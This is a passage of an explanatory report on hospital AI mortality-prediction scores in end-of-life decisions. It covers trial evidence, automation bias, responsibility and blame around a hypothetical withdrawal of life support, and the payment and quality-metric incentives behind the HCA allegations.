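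*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, a pilot study at an Indiana medical centre, compared 42 patients whose doctors received alerts with the model's risk estimate with 42 similar patients from the month before the alerts started. Doctors planned a goals-of-care conversation or a palliative care consultation for nine patients in the alert group and four in the earlier group. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a standard chi-square test on those numbers gives about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference.

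*Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme at eight hospitals in BJC HealthCare, the system associated with Washington University in St Louis. The programme combined a mortality model with training for more than 300 clinicians, messages sent by a person and extra palliative care staff. Among doctors who answered an alert about a patient with no recorded conversation about end-of-life care, 54% chose to start one and another 24% asked the palliative care team to do it.

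| | Comparison | Sample | Conversations or consultations | Treatment and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Randomised, in steps | 20,506 patients | 3.4% to 13.5% of high-risk appointments | Less cancer drug treatment just before death; no difference in intensive care, hospice or deaths in hospital |
| Mayo Clinic | Randomised, in steps | 1,717 patients analysed | Consultation rate 44% higher | Fewer readmissions (exploratory) |
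| Duke | Before and after | 479 hospital stays | 6.0% to 56.5% of stays | Compared only by whether a conversation took place |
| Indiana | Before and after | 84 patients | Planned for 4 of 42, then 9 of 42 | No significant difference; 12 deaths, then 9 |
| BJC HealthCare | Before and after | 146,257 stays in 2021; 167,681 in 2024 | 1.2% to 6.7% of stays | Mortality index fell from 0.92 to 0.62 |

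Clinicians at BJC held conversations in 6.7% of stays in 2024, or about 11,200 conversations. The programme flagged only 13,976 patients over all four years, so clinicians probably held many of the conversations without an alert, and training may have mattered as much as the model.

### From conversations to treatment

Among the Pennsylvania patients who died, 10.4% of those under usual care received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 7.5% of those in the group with the prompts. Manz and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.25, but the raw figures give about 0.70, so most of the apparent effect comes from the statistical adjustment. Only 24 patients in the usual-care group had received such treatment. Among the patients whom the model flagged, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted result just missed statistical significance.

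No other end-of-life outcome changed measurably. With the prompts, 15.7% of patients who died had been in intensive care in their last 30 days, compared with 16.9% without them. The share who died in hospital was 11.9% with the prompts and 11.7% without, and the share enrolled in hospice was 60.6% with the prompts and 59.6% without.

The prompts may have reached too few people to change these figures. Only 31.4% of the patients who died had a recorded conversation, even with the prompts. Patients may also use the conversation to ask for more treatment. In the later Pennsylvania trial, 62.1% of the 1,166 people who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. Takvorian and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in palliative care referrals or aggressive care near death, although those groups differed only in the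 extra prompts.

The Duke figures compare patients who had a recorded planning conversation with patients who didn't, whether or not anyone had sent an alert. Doctors wrote a new do-not-resuscitate order for 29.0% of the first group and 10.8% of the second, and discharged 22.2% of the first group to hospice compared with 12.6% of the second. Doctors probably talk first to patients they think are dying. Walter and colleagues weighted the two groups to match on recorded characteristics, but this can't correct for what a doctor noticed at the bedside. The conversations probably still had some effect, because the template included an instruction to ask about resuscitation.

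A 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review presents Mayo's readmission results as more definite than the researchers did. It reports that readmissions fell by 25% within 60 days and 28% within 90. The trial found odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.72, which the researchers called exploratory evidence. A 25% fall in the odds means a smaller percentage fall in the rate. If 30% of patients would otherwise have been readmitted within 60 days, an odds ratio of 0.75 would reduce that to about 24%, a fall of about a fifth. Readmissions also fall when patients enter hospice or die at home, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better health. The article also says patients' quality of life improved, but quality of life was not among the trial's listed outcomes.

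The fall in BJC's mortality index is even harder to interpret. The index divides deaths by the number expected from patients' recorded conditions. It can fall because care improves, because more patients die after leaving hospital, or because staff record more of their illnesses. Saleska and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so they can't tell which of these explains the fall.

*A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* describes how the University of Missouri's hospital introduced alerts for patients with a score above 50%, first in its medical intensive care unit and then everywhere else. Researchers followed the results for 16 weeks before the introduction and 43 weeks after. Palliative care consultations and do-not-resuscitate orders did not increase. Staff recorded more advance directives (patients' written instructions) immediately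 after the introduction, but the rate had been falling steeply until then. The model also ranked patients much less accurately than it had during development, and the hospital switched it off after 16 months.

None of these projects reported how often doctors withdrew life support, and some excluded the patients most likely to face that decision. Duke excluded anyone admitted to intensive care within 24 hours, and the Indiana pilot excluded patients transferred directly there. These projects are therefore weak evidence that scores don't influence withdrawal. For patients with severe head injuries, the study by Murray and colleagues remains more relevant than any of the newer ones.

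### Following a wrong score

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to follow a computer's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of this bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

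| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

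A doctor's overall accuracy with such a system depends on how often the system is right:

overall accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here *a* is the share of suggestions that are right, *r* is the doctor's accuracy when the suggestion is right, and *w* is her accuracy when it is wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, a system that was right 70% of the time would give an overall accuracy of about 62%. If it were right 95% of the time and they followed it to the same extent, overall accuracy would be about 77%. The doctors would still misjudge four out of five of the patients who got a wrong suggestion, which a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss.

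These numbers come from diagnosis with a simulated product that was wrong unusually often, so they can't be applied to decisions about life support. A mammogram suggestion is either right or wrong, but a patient's survival doesn't show that an 85% risk of death was wrong. To test doctors with a wrong prognosis, researchers would need cases in which the risk is well established. They might take patients like Ruth with a true risk of 45%, show doctors identical records except for a score of either 45% or 85%, and ask whether they would continue treatment. If the doctors who saw 85% chose withdrawal more often, the difference would measure the score's influence. None of the hospital projects gave doctors deliberately wrong predictions.

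Wrong advice is easier to recognise if doctors share a standard for judging it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a simulation in which intensive care physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Before the experiment, other doctors tried the cases and agreed with 93% of the investigators' ratings of what was safe or unsafe. Doctors agree much less about prognosis, as Elmer and colleagues found with cardiac arrest patients, so a doctor who distrusts Ruth's 85% has no comparable standard to check it against.

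A clinician who withdraws life support because of a mistaken score is unlikely to learn from the mistake. A biopsy can show a radiologist that the computer was wrong, but a patient's death after life support is withdrawn seems to confirm the score even if the score was wrong.

### What an explanation can reveal

Many systems, including OSF HealthCare's, show which inputs raised or lowered a prediction. This could help clinicians spot some errors. Suppose Ruth's screen showed that a low coma score accounted for much of her 85% predicted risk of death. If her doctor knew that a nurse had recorded the score while Ruth was heavily sedated, the doctor would have a specific reason to discount the estimate.

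But this kind of explanation covers only the information the model used. If the model had never received Ruth's latest brain scan, the screen would still correctly list her age, blood pressure and coma score, and nothing would look wrong. The list might even make the doctor more confident, because each factor on it is a plausible reason for a poor outlook.

Clinicians ask for the reasons behind a score. Jacob Strand, the chair of palliative care at the Mayo Clinic and a co-author of its trial, told Becker's Hospital Review that they "like to know: What goes into this". An explanation that only makes clinicians more willing to accept recommendations will also lead them to accept more wrong ones. Explanations improve clinicians' judgement only if they reject wrong advice more often without rejecting right advice to the same degree. To measure that, researchers have to give clinicians both right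 and wrong advice, with and without explanations. The hospital projects did not compare clinicians who saw an explanation with clinicians who didn't, so their results don't show whether explanations protect patients from a wrong mortality score.

The Indiana pilot shows that a simple measure of agreement can overstate how far doctors defer to a model. The researchers had told the doctors in advance which variables the model used, and the doctors then agreed that all 42 flagged patients were at risk of dying within 30 days. When asked how high the risk was, however, the doctors rated it as mild in 17 of the patients, only one of whom died. The 71% agreement at NYU Langone could also mean that doctors accepted the flag but kept their own judgement.

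### Ignoring good advice

Doctors can also pay too little attention to a score that is right. In Indiana, they agreed with every flag but planned a conversation or palliative care consultation for only nine of the 42 patients. In Pennsylvania, clinicians recorded no conversation at more than 86% of appointments with high-risk patients, even with the emails and reminders. Strand said clinicians at Mayo were sceptical of the tool's recommendations when the palliative care team had not first built a relationship with them.

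Some of this inaction may have been reasonable. The Pennsylvania model flagged anyone with a predicted risk of death of 10% or more, and about 65% of the high-risk patients were still alive when the study ended. Some patients may also have been too distressed to talk that day, and some clinicians may have held the conversation without using the form that the researchers counted. To tell when clinicians were wrong to ignore a flag, researchers would need to know which patients wanted a conversation and never got one.

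One remedy is to make the recommended action the default, so that it happens unless somebody objects. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care*, such a default significantly increased the use of palliative care in a randomised trial at 15 community cancer clinics in the Tennessee Oncology network. An algorithm selected patients with advanced cancer, and each patient's doctor had 48 hours to opt out. If the doctor did not, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a palliative care visit.

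CancerNetwork's *Intervention increases palliative cancer care consultations lowers EOL care* reports that doctors let the referral stand for 265 patients, or 89.5%. Of those 265, 166 (62.6%) accepted the visit, so patients declined far more often than their doctors did. The count doesn't show whether doctors considered each case and agreed or never opened the message. The trial did not show a benefit to quality of life. An investigator told The ASCO Post, in *How embedding an algorithm based referral system into electronic health records*, that patients had received different amounts of palliative care at different stages of their illness, which could have hidden a benefit.

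A doctor's silence about a palliative care visit does little harm, because the patient still has to agree to it. Ruth can't answer the phone, so she could not agree or refuse. If a hospital applied the same default to withdrawing life support, its records would show that a doctor had agreed when he had been too busy to read the message. None of the hospitals in these studies has used the default for withdrawing life support.

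## How does a decision come to be blamed on the algorithm?

Suppose Ruth's hospital did make withdrawing life support the default for patients with a high enough score. In this invented case, the software vendor, the hospital committee, the IT staff, the doctor and Ruth's husband can each say that somebody else made the decision.

### From the vendor to the family

The vendor trained its model to predict death before discharge, because hospitals record that outcome for every patient. Under this label, a patient who leaves hospital permanently unconscious counts the same as one who walks out. The vendor has therefore decided which outcome matters. If anyone complains, the vendor can reply that it only sells predictions and that hospitals decide how to use them.

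The committee sets the threshold at 80%. By the net benefit calculation described earlier, this threshold treats a mistaken withdrawal as 4 times as bad as a correct withdrawal is good. A 95% threshold would make it 19 times as bad. The committee may never have discussed either ratio, and may have picked 80% because it produced a manageable number of flags. Its members can say that they only wrote a policy and that a doctor reviews every case.

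The IT staff then set up the software so that a score above 80% places a draft order for withdrawal in the patient's record. They could have had it draft a request for a second opinion or a one-week trial of treatment instead. With withdrawal as the default, a doctor only has to click to agree, but has to delete the draft and write a reason to disagree. The IT staff can say that they built what the committee asked for.

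Ruth's doctor finds the draft near the end of a busy shift and signs it. By signing, she accepts that a 15% chance of leaving hospital alive does not justify more treatment for Ruth. She may have good reasons, but she can also say that the model predicts death better than she does and that Ruth met the hospital's criteria.

The doctor tells Ruth's husband that, according to the computer, his wife has no chance. This reduces a 15% chance to zero and presents a judgement about whether that chance is worth taking as a fact about Ruth. Her husband might have known whether she would take a 15% chance, but nobody asks him, because there seems to be nothing left to decide. He agrees to the withdrawal. The doctor can then point to his consent, and he can say that he only accepted the computer's finding.

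### Why the prediction can't supply the decision

An 85% risk of death implies that treatment should stop only if somebody adds a value judgment, such as "a 15% chance of the life Ruth would probably have is not worth this treatment to her". Records of which past patients died cannot establish that judgment.

A simple formula separates the two parts. Let s be the chance that treatment saves Ruth, v the value to her of the life she would then have, and b the burden of the treatment on the same scale. Continuing is worthwhile for her if:

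s × v > b

When s is 0.15, v has to be more than about 6.7 times b. If a better model lowered s to 0.10, v would have to be more than 10 times b. The model supplies only s. Nobody can measure v and b this precisely, but the formula shows why two patients with the same 85% risk can have good reasons to choose differently.

Values still matter when the chance of survival is very low. No model can establish from a limited number of records that s is exactly zero. If it were zero, treatment could not save Ruth however much she valued her life, but her family might still want another day so that a relative could reach the hospital.

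A better objection is that people can settle the value question in advance. Prince and colleagues argue that if professionals have already agreed on a threshold for withholding treatment, more accurate predictions would give them a firmer basis for applying it. This is true, but they would then be applying the committee's view of v and b to every patient. A uniform rule may be defensible for rationing, where fairness can require treating similar patients alike, but it is much harder to defend as a judgement about what is good for Ruth, who might value a small chance more than the committee members would.

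Software might one day predict Ruth's values as well. Prince and colleagues favour developing such tools but don't think doctors must follow the result. They add that patients may prefer a relative to decide for them, even if they know the relative is less accurate. Respect for patients could then rule out using the software, or at least relying on it without the family.

### Is anybody responsible?

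In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Giubilini (2025) explains the reasoning in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. People are usually responsible for an outcome only if they could have known what would happen and had some power over it. If a machine changes its own rules while it runs, neither its developers nor its users may meet those conditions.

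One of Matthias's examples is a program for detecting lung cancer that is designed to miss as few cases as possible. It therefore raises more false alarms, and some healthy people suffer anxiety, expense and the side effects of unnecessary treatment. He thinks nobody is responsible for this harm.

The responsibility gap might apply to an error in Ruth's 85% risk estimate. If the model overestimated her risk because of a pattern in the data that nobody could have noticed, perhaps nobody is to blame for the error. The gap does not apply to the withdrawal, because the doctor knew that signing the order would end Ruth's life support, and she could have refused.

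Giubilini argues that the dispute depends on what kind of responsibility people mean, and distinguishes three kinds using terms from the philosopher David Shoemaker. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects their character or values, so that others can praise or blame them for it. Someone is answerable if others can expect them to explain their reasons. Someone is accountable if others can demand an explanation or impose a penalty because they broke a norm that defines their relationship, as a doctor does by failing to protect a patient.

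A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Maximilian Kiener, another philosopher Giubilini discusses, says people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to prevent it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it does not, because people have no general duty to check for hidden vases. Doctors do have a duty to prevent harm to their patients, so Ruth's doctor would owe an explanation even if she could not have detected the model's error.

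Some philosophers conclude that there is no responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard points out that doctors' own reasoning is often opaque, even to themselves, and that people hold them responsible anyway. On this view, a doctor who relied on a wrong diagnosis from AI could answer that the tool was known to be more accurate than she was. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby reply in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) that such arguments assume the accepted standard of care is good enough.

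Whoever is right about diagnosis, a model's accuracy doesn't fully explain a doctor's decision to withdraw life support. It would explain why Ruth's doctor believed the 85%, but not why she thought a 15% chance of survival was too small.

The problem of many hands describes Ruth's case better than a responsibility gap does. It arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for all of it. In a responsibility gap, nobody has enough knowledge or control to be held responsible. In Ruth's hospital, several people each had some of both. The committee chose the threshold without ever having seen Ruth, and the doctor who had seen her may not have known how they chose it.

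Hospitals also divide the work. Lang and colleagues note that specialised committees and review boards often decide on high-risk care, so it is too simple to picture a lone doctor deferring to a computer. *Forecasting Mortality*, Mokhtari-Dizaji's student article for the Cornell Policy Review, cites national surveys in which about three-quarters of American hospitals said that several bodies share responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. Having more reviewers may catch more errors, but it also gives each reviewer more colleagues to blame.

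People can share the work and still be responsible for it. The committee can be fully answerable for choosing 80%, and the vendor for choosing death before discharge as the outcome. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI in gastroenterology, accepts that developers, institutions, clinicians and regulators all shape a recommendation, but it assigns ultimate responsibility for the patient to health professionals and the institutions that use the system. Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved jointly accept responsibility where a gap would otherwise remain. In Ruth's case, one of them would still have to explain why her own treatment stopped.

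### Blaming the model and being blamed for its error

When Ruth's doctor says that the computer gives Ruth no chance, the doctor shifts responsibility from people to the software. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. This happens when someone uses a technology to act, obscures their own moral responsibility for the action, and lets the technology's involvement discourage others from demanding that they account for it.

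The doctor may be doing this only to soften bad news. It would be worse if the committee had chosen 80% because the intensive care unit was short of beds and a higher threshold would have freed too few. Ruth's husband would hear about her score but never learn about the shortage. He would have no way to dispute the score, and he wouldn't know to argue about whether her care was worth a bed.

Software can also encourage people to treat it as responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted care, warns that chatbots which imitate attentiveness lead users to assign moral responsibility to systems that have none. The effect is probably weaker for mortality scores, because a percentage on a screen doesn't imitate a caring person. But the doctor's phrase has a similar result, because it makes the computer sound like a colleague who has examined Ruth and given up on her.

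People can also shift responsibility in the other direction, from the system to a person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and describes how people may assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

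Suppose an audit finds that Ruth's 85% relied on a coma score recorded while she was heavily sedated. The vendor says it warned about sedation in its instructions, and the hospital says a doctor signed the order. The doctor did not choose the outcome, the threshold or the default, but only her name is on the order. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that clinicians may be held legally liable for errors they could barely control.

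*Ethics of AI in Medicine* says that the treating clinician is generally responsible in such cases, unless the technology had a fault that she could not have foreseen or discovered. Ruth's doctor could have questioned the coma score if Ruth's notes recorded the sedation. But the doctor probably could not have discovered a programming error that doubled every patient's risk without any visible sign.

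The moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. After the accidents that Elish studied, everybody could see that something had gone wrong, but Ruth's death would look like a correct prediction. Without the audit, nobody would have a reason to blame the doctor. She could also refuse to sign, a power that many operators in a crumple zone lack. How much that power mattered depends on whether she had time to check the score and whether the hospital punished doctors who overrode it.

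The same doctor could therefore blame the model when she speaks to the family and take the blame for the model's error after the audit. Nobody would discuss the committee's threshold in either conversation.

### The case for using a model

The strongest argument for using these models is based on how doctors decide without them. Prince and colleagues describe doctors weighing many factors subjectively and opaquely, with no common standard. A clinician may be unable to say why she recommends stopping life support, and may supply her reasons only afterwards. Decisions based on scarce resources often rest on one person's judgement rather than systematic data, so bias or rationing can go unnoticed. Hospitals will keep making these decisions with or without AI, so the fair comparison is with how doctors decide now.

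The Amsterdam experiment revealed some of these hidden priorities. Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to have a relatively large effect, but age mattered more. A department that learned this about itself could ask whether it gives up too early on healthy 85-year-olds, which would be hard to ask if each doctor's reasons went unstated.

Explicit criteria also give families something to challenge. If Ruth's doctor says that in her experience patients like this don't do well, Ruth's husband has little to argue with. If she shows him a form where she has recorded that Ruth would find her likely disabilities unacceptable, he can tell her she is wrong. Prince and colleagues suggest that software could also display the recommendations that follow from different principles of fair allocation for the same patient, and leave the choice between them to people with the authority to make it. Such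 a display would make it harder for a hospital to pass off rationing as a medical fact.

This is a good argument for explicit criteria, though a hospital could write its criteria on paper without using a prediction model. Prince and colleagues also weaken the argument by accepting some models that nobody can explain. They argue that greater accuracy can outweigh the loss of transparency, especially as doctors' reasoning is opaque too. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis, since a patient mainly wants the right answer. But they also say that disputes about futility often arise because families don't know the real reason for withdrawal, and families would not learn that reason from an unexplained score.

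Prince and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add a third opinion to a dispute that already has two. They also require the model to be at least as accurate as the alternatives, but do not consider accuracy sufficient. Thoral and colleagues concede that their method shows how much a criterion influenced doctors, but not why doctors considered it relevant. Their finding about age, for instance, doesn't settle whether age should count.

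### Does a signature keep the decision with a person?

Prince and colleagues support the use of AI on the condition that it helps people communicate and deliberate, while doctors or courts keep final responsibility and consider everything relevant. Thoral and colleagues likewise say that their system should not replace clinical judgement. Ruth's hospital appears to meet this condition, because a doctor signed the order.

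Two doctors could sign the order to withdraw Ruth's life support for different reasons, and the signature in the record would look the same. The first examines Ruth, looks at a new brain scan that the model did not have, and asks her husband what she would accept. He says that she dreaded depending on others, and the doctor concludes that she would refuse further treatment. The second doctor reads the model's 85% estimate and signs on that basis alone.

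The two doctors differ in what would have changed their minds. The first would have continued treatment if Ruth's husband had said she could accept a dependent life. The second would have continued only if the score had been below 80%, so in effect the committee made the decision.

In Shoemaker's terms, the signature makes both doctors accountable, because the hospital knows whom to question. But only the first doctor can explain why Ruth's treatment should have stopped, while the second can explain only why the draft order appeared. A formal sign-off therefore meets, on paper, the part of the condition about final responsibility, but it does not show whether anyone deliberated or considered everything relevant.

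Making doctors formally responsible for a decision can even push them towards following the model's recommendation. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes a hypothetical case from Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and his colleagues. An AI tool rates a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends holding them in a psychiatric unit. The patient's doctor disagrees. Hospital policy leaves the decision to her, but she worries about her liability if she ignores the recommendation. Ruth's doctor might have the same worry about deleting the draft order.

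Prince and colleagues also suggest that AI tools might spare doctors the burden of explaining a prognosis, if the tools explain it in a way that suits the family. This is hard to reconcile with their condition. When Ruth's doctor explains the prognosis herself, she has to put her reasons into words and hear the husband's reply. If software takes over that conversation, the doctor may sign without learning that Ruth would have wanted the 15% chance.

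### What clinicians and ethicists say

Researchers in British Columbia interviewed ten physicians and five nurse practitioners between April 2024 and March 2025 about AI mortality predictions near the end of life. Participants commonly wanted to use a prediction as one piece of information alongside their own assessment. One feared that some doctors would stop thinking and pass on the computer's number. Another imagined a hospital refusing a treatment because the software predicted that the patient had three months to live. Several wanted clinicians to be free not to use the tools.

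One participant saw an advantage in pointing to the algorithm. Families sometimes suspect that a doctor wants the bed for another patient or is dismissing their religious beliefs, and they might accept an estimate more easily if it did not seem to come from the doctor. Citing the algorithm could calm a painful conversation, and the family's suspicion may be unfair. But if the hospital did need the bed, citing the algorithm would hide that from the family.

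The sample was small, and the researchers did not interview patients or relatives, so the study offers only clinicians' guesses about how families would react. Some clinicians thought a more certain forecast would take away patients' hope, while others thought it could help patients decide how to spend the time they had left. Most considered the patient's consent necessary, although a few thought patients should consent to hearing the result rather than to running the model.

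Kusterbeck reports that Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and their colleagues interviewed 45 palliative care providers at four American academic medical centres. The providers saw AI prognosis as a form of screening for the end of life. Doctors normally follow a positive screening result with further tests before they act on it, so a score used this way would seldom lead automatically to an order. Huber warns clinicians against focusing too heavily on the score and neglecting quality of life, family and spiritual needs.

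Mokhtari-Dizaji cites an interview study by Lena Petersson and colleagues in which one emergency physician worried that others might read a mortality prediction "as giving the patient a death sentence". Matthew Hanna, a pathologist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told Kusterbeck that AI tools do not absolve clinicians of responsibility. He also wants patients to know when AI influences decisions about their care.

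Collins and his colleagues looked for real cases involving AI in hospital ethics consultations, where staff or families ask for help with a moral disagreement. They found no documented cases, so they wrote hypothetical ones. In one, two physicians disagree about a diagnosis, and an AI system's output supports one physician's view. Collins asks whether that output is another piece of data or breaks the tie. Ruth's doctors would face the same question if one wanted to continue treatment and the other wanted to stop.

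Neither Kusterbeck nor Prince and colleagues report a real case in which anyone attributed a withdrawal of life support to a model. Prince and colleagues describe the use of AI in futility decisions as still largely theoretical. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred. Collins said that his institutions use a fair amount of AI, and that problems may be arising without reaching an ethics consultation. In the invented case, nobody would have asked for a consultation, because Ruth's husband agreed to the withdrawal after hearing that she had no chance.

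## How do costs, quality ratings and shortages encourage such use?

A hospital can have reasons to end Ruth's treatment that are unrelated to her prognosis. Each extra day may cost it money, another patient may need her bed, and her death may count against its published results. A score of 85% can give staff a medical explanation for acting on these reasons.

### A fixed payment for each stay

Ruth is 74, so Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, probably covers her. Traditional Medicare generally pays a hospital one amount for the whole stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and the procedures she has. If Ruth stays longer, the hospital's costs rise but its payment usually does not:

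margin = payment − initial cost − (daily cost × days)

Suppose the payment is $60,000, Ruth's surgery and first scans cost $20,000, and each day in intensive care costs $5,000. On day four the hospital is $20,000 ahead. It breaks even on day eight, and by day 20 it has lost $60,000.

However, Medicare pays extra for exceptionally expensive stays, although the extra covers only part of the additional cost. It also pays much more for patients who spend more than four days on a ventilator and have a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for the breathing tube. A hospital could therefore do better financially by treating Ruth for longer. Since 2018, Medicare has also paid less for some diagnoses when a hospital discharges a patient to hospice unusually early.

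Some private insurers create the opposite incentive. Commercial insurers often pay several thousand dollars a day for a room, according to a KFF Health News report on accusations that the hospital chain HCA Healthcare admitted emergency patients who did not need to stay. Under that arrangement, a hospital loses more money on an empty bed than on a long stay.

### A full intensive care unit

Much of Ruth's $5,000 a day covers salaries and equipment that the hospital pays for whether she is there or not. The hospital gains more financially from ending her stay if another paying patient is waiting for the bed. That patient may also be in danger, so a doctor who considers the queue isn't necessarily thinking about money.

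The intensive care model described earlier flagged 68 patients, eight of whom would have survived with continued treatment. If doctors withdrew life support from all 68 and this shortened each stay by five days, the unit would gain 340 bed-days. Forty of those would come from the eight people who would have lived, but an occupancy report would show only the total.

This pressure can affect doctors even if nobody orders them to ration care. If a manager asks every morning which patients could leave, a list sorted by predicted risk of death is a convenient place to start. The doctor may then raise withdrawal of life support with Ruth's family days earlier than she would have in a half-empty unit, and sincerely believe the score was her reason.

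### Which deaths count against a hospital

Critics often say that a hospital can improve its mortality figures by moving dying patients to hospice, but this depends on which deaths the measure counts. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients at a hospital die within 30 days. At first all 100 die in the hospital. The hospital then starts moving 30 of every 100 dying patients to hospice shortly before death.

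| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 100 | 70 |
| Deaths in hospice within 30 days | 0 | 30 |
| In-hospital death rate | 10% | 7% |
| 30-day death rate | 10% | 10% |

The main federal measures count deaths within 30 days of admission. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adjusts hospitals' payments for such deaths after heart attack, heart failure, chronic lung disease and heart bypass surgery, according to a webinar transcript from its contractor, Quality Reporting Center's *Reviewing Your Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2025). If a man with heart failure enters hospice on day six and dies on day ten, his death still counts against the hospital.

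The hospital's rating itself depends on a mortality-prediction model. CMS uses patients' ages and recorded illnesses to estimate two numbers: the deaths expected at an average hospital with the same patients, and the deaths predicted once this hospital's own record is taken into account. Then:

adjusted death rate = (predicted deaths / expected deaths) × national death rate

A hospital with 55 predicted deaths and 50 expected deaths has an adjusted rate of 13.2% if the national rate is 12%. As with BJC HealthCare's mortality index, recording patients' illnesses more fully can lower this rate even if no more patients survive.

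Federal measures leave out some hospice patients. According to a presentation from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), the measures for specific conditions exclude anyone who was in hospice during the year before admission or entered it on the first day. They do not exclude patients merely because they received comfort care or had a do-not-resuscitate order. According to ICD10monitor's *The Hybrid Hospital-Wide All-Cause Readmission and Mortality Measures*, the hospital-wide measure, which covers many conditions, excludes patients who enrol in hospice within two days of admission and those admitted mainly for cancer who enrol at any point during the stay.

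These exclusions make sense because a hospital should not look worse for admitting someone who had already chosen hospice. But they also reward enrolling patients in hospice very early in their stay. A hospital could remove a heart failure patient's death from its rating by moving the patient to hospice on the first day, but not on the sixth. An alert that takes only hours after admission to identify patients who are likely to die could help staff enrol them in time, even if its purpose was to prompt a conversation.

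From fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, CMS's stroke mortality measure also covers patients in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare run by private insurers, according to a summary by the Quality Reporting Center (2026).

State measures can be easier to influence. Maryland's mortality measure leaves hospice patients out of both the deaths and the patient total, according to CRISP's *QBR Mortality User Guide RY25* (2024), and it also leaves out some patients receiving palliative care. New York requires hospitals to report risk-adjusted in-hospital deaths from sepsis and publicly identifies high and low performers, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds use of in-hospital mortality as a sepsis quality metric* (2024).

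The choice of measure can change how hospitals compare on sepsis deaths. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and underinsured patients, appeared to have more sepsis deaths than other hospitals. ContagionLive's *Higher Sepsis Mortality in Safety-Net Hospitals Linked to Fewer Post-Discharge Care Options* (2024) reports that the difference disappeared when researchers counted deaths within 30 days. The other hospitals had more opportunities to discharge dying patients to hospice, so their better figures may reflect that access and aren't evidence of manipulation.

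A patient may enter hospice without leaving the building. The Hospitalist describes a woman who deteriorated in intensive care, entered a hospice unit after staff discussed her goals with the family, and died the next day. The article raises the question of whether her death should count against the hospital, and whether the answer would change if the family had refused hospice. Under a measure that counts only hospital deaths, her transfer could change the result even if it made little difference to her care.

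### The allegations against HCA

The best-known accusation that a hospital company used end-of-life care to improve its figures concerns HCA. NBC News published it on 21 June 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics* describes the report in detail. NBC interviewed 27 doctors and six nurses who worked, or had worked, at 16 HCA hospitals in seven states. All of them said their hospitals had pushed palliative and hospice care to improve figures such as deaths in hospital, readmissions and length of stay.

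NBC said that internal documents and staff text messages supported them. One document recommended considering palliative care for "patients with prolonged length of stay". Referring patients only because of a long stay would be suspicious, but a patient who has spent three weeks in intensive care may well need help with symptoms and decisions.

Staff at two of the hospitals described an algorithm called the vulnerability index, which identified the patients most likely to die soon. Those who ranked high became candidates for palliative care. The systems at NYU Langone and OSF HealthCare work the same way, and neither the index nor the referral is improper in itself. HCA declined to discuss the algorithm with NBC, so outsiders have no accuracy figures for it. If it resembled OSF's model, about three in four of the patients it flagged would have survived the prediction period, and pressure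 to move flagged patients into hospice would have been dangerous.

NBC also obtained an internal analysis, about three years old at the time, from one HCA hospital. Almost one-third of the hospital's palliative care consultations had ended with the patient entering inpatient hospice or leaving the hospital with a hospice plan. Palliative care teams see many dying patients, so the figure could be appropriate. To interpret it, a reviewer would need to know how sick the patients were, what they wanted, and how often similar consultations led to hospice elsewhere.

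HCA denied the claims. Its spokesman, Ed Fishbough, said only a physician's independent medical judgement determined care. He said NBC had refused to help the company get patients' permission to discuss their cases, and that ignoring their medical records was misleading. HCA also defended linking executives' pay to mortality and length of stay, which it called common measures of quality.

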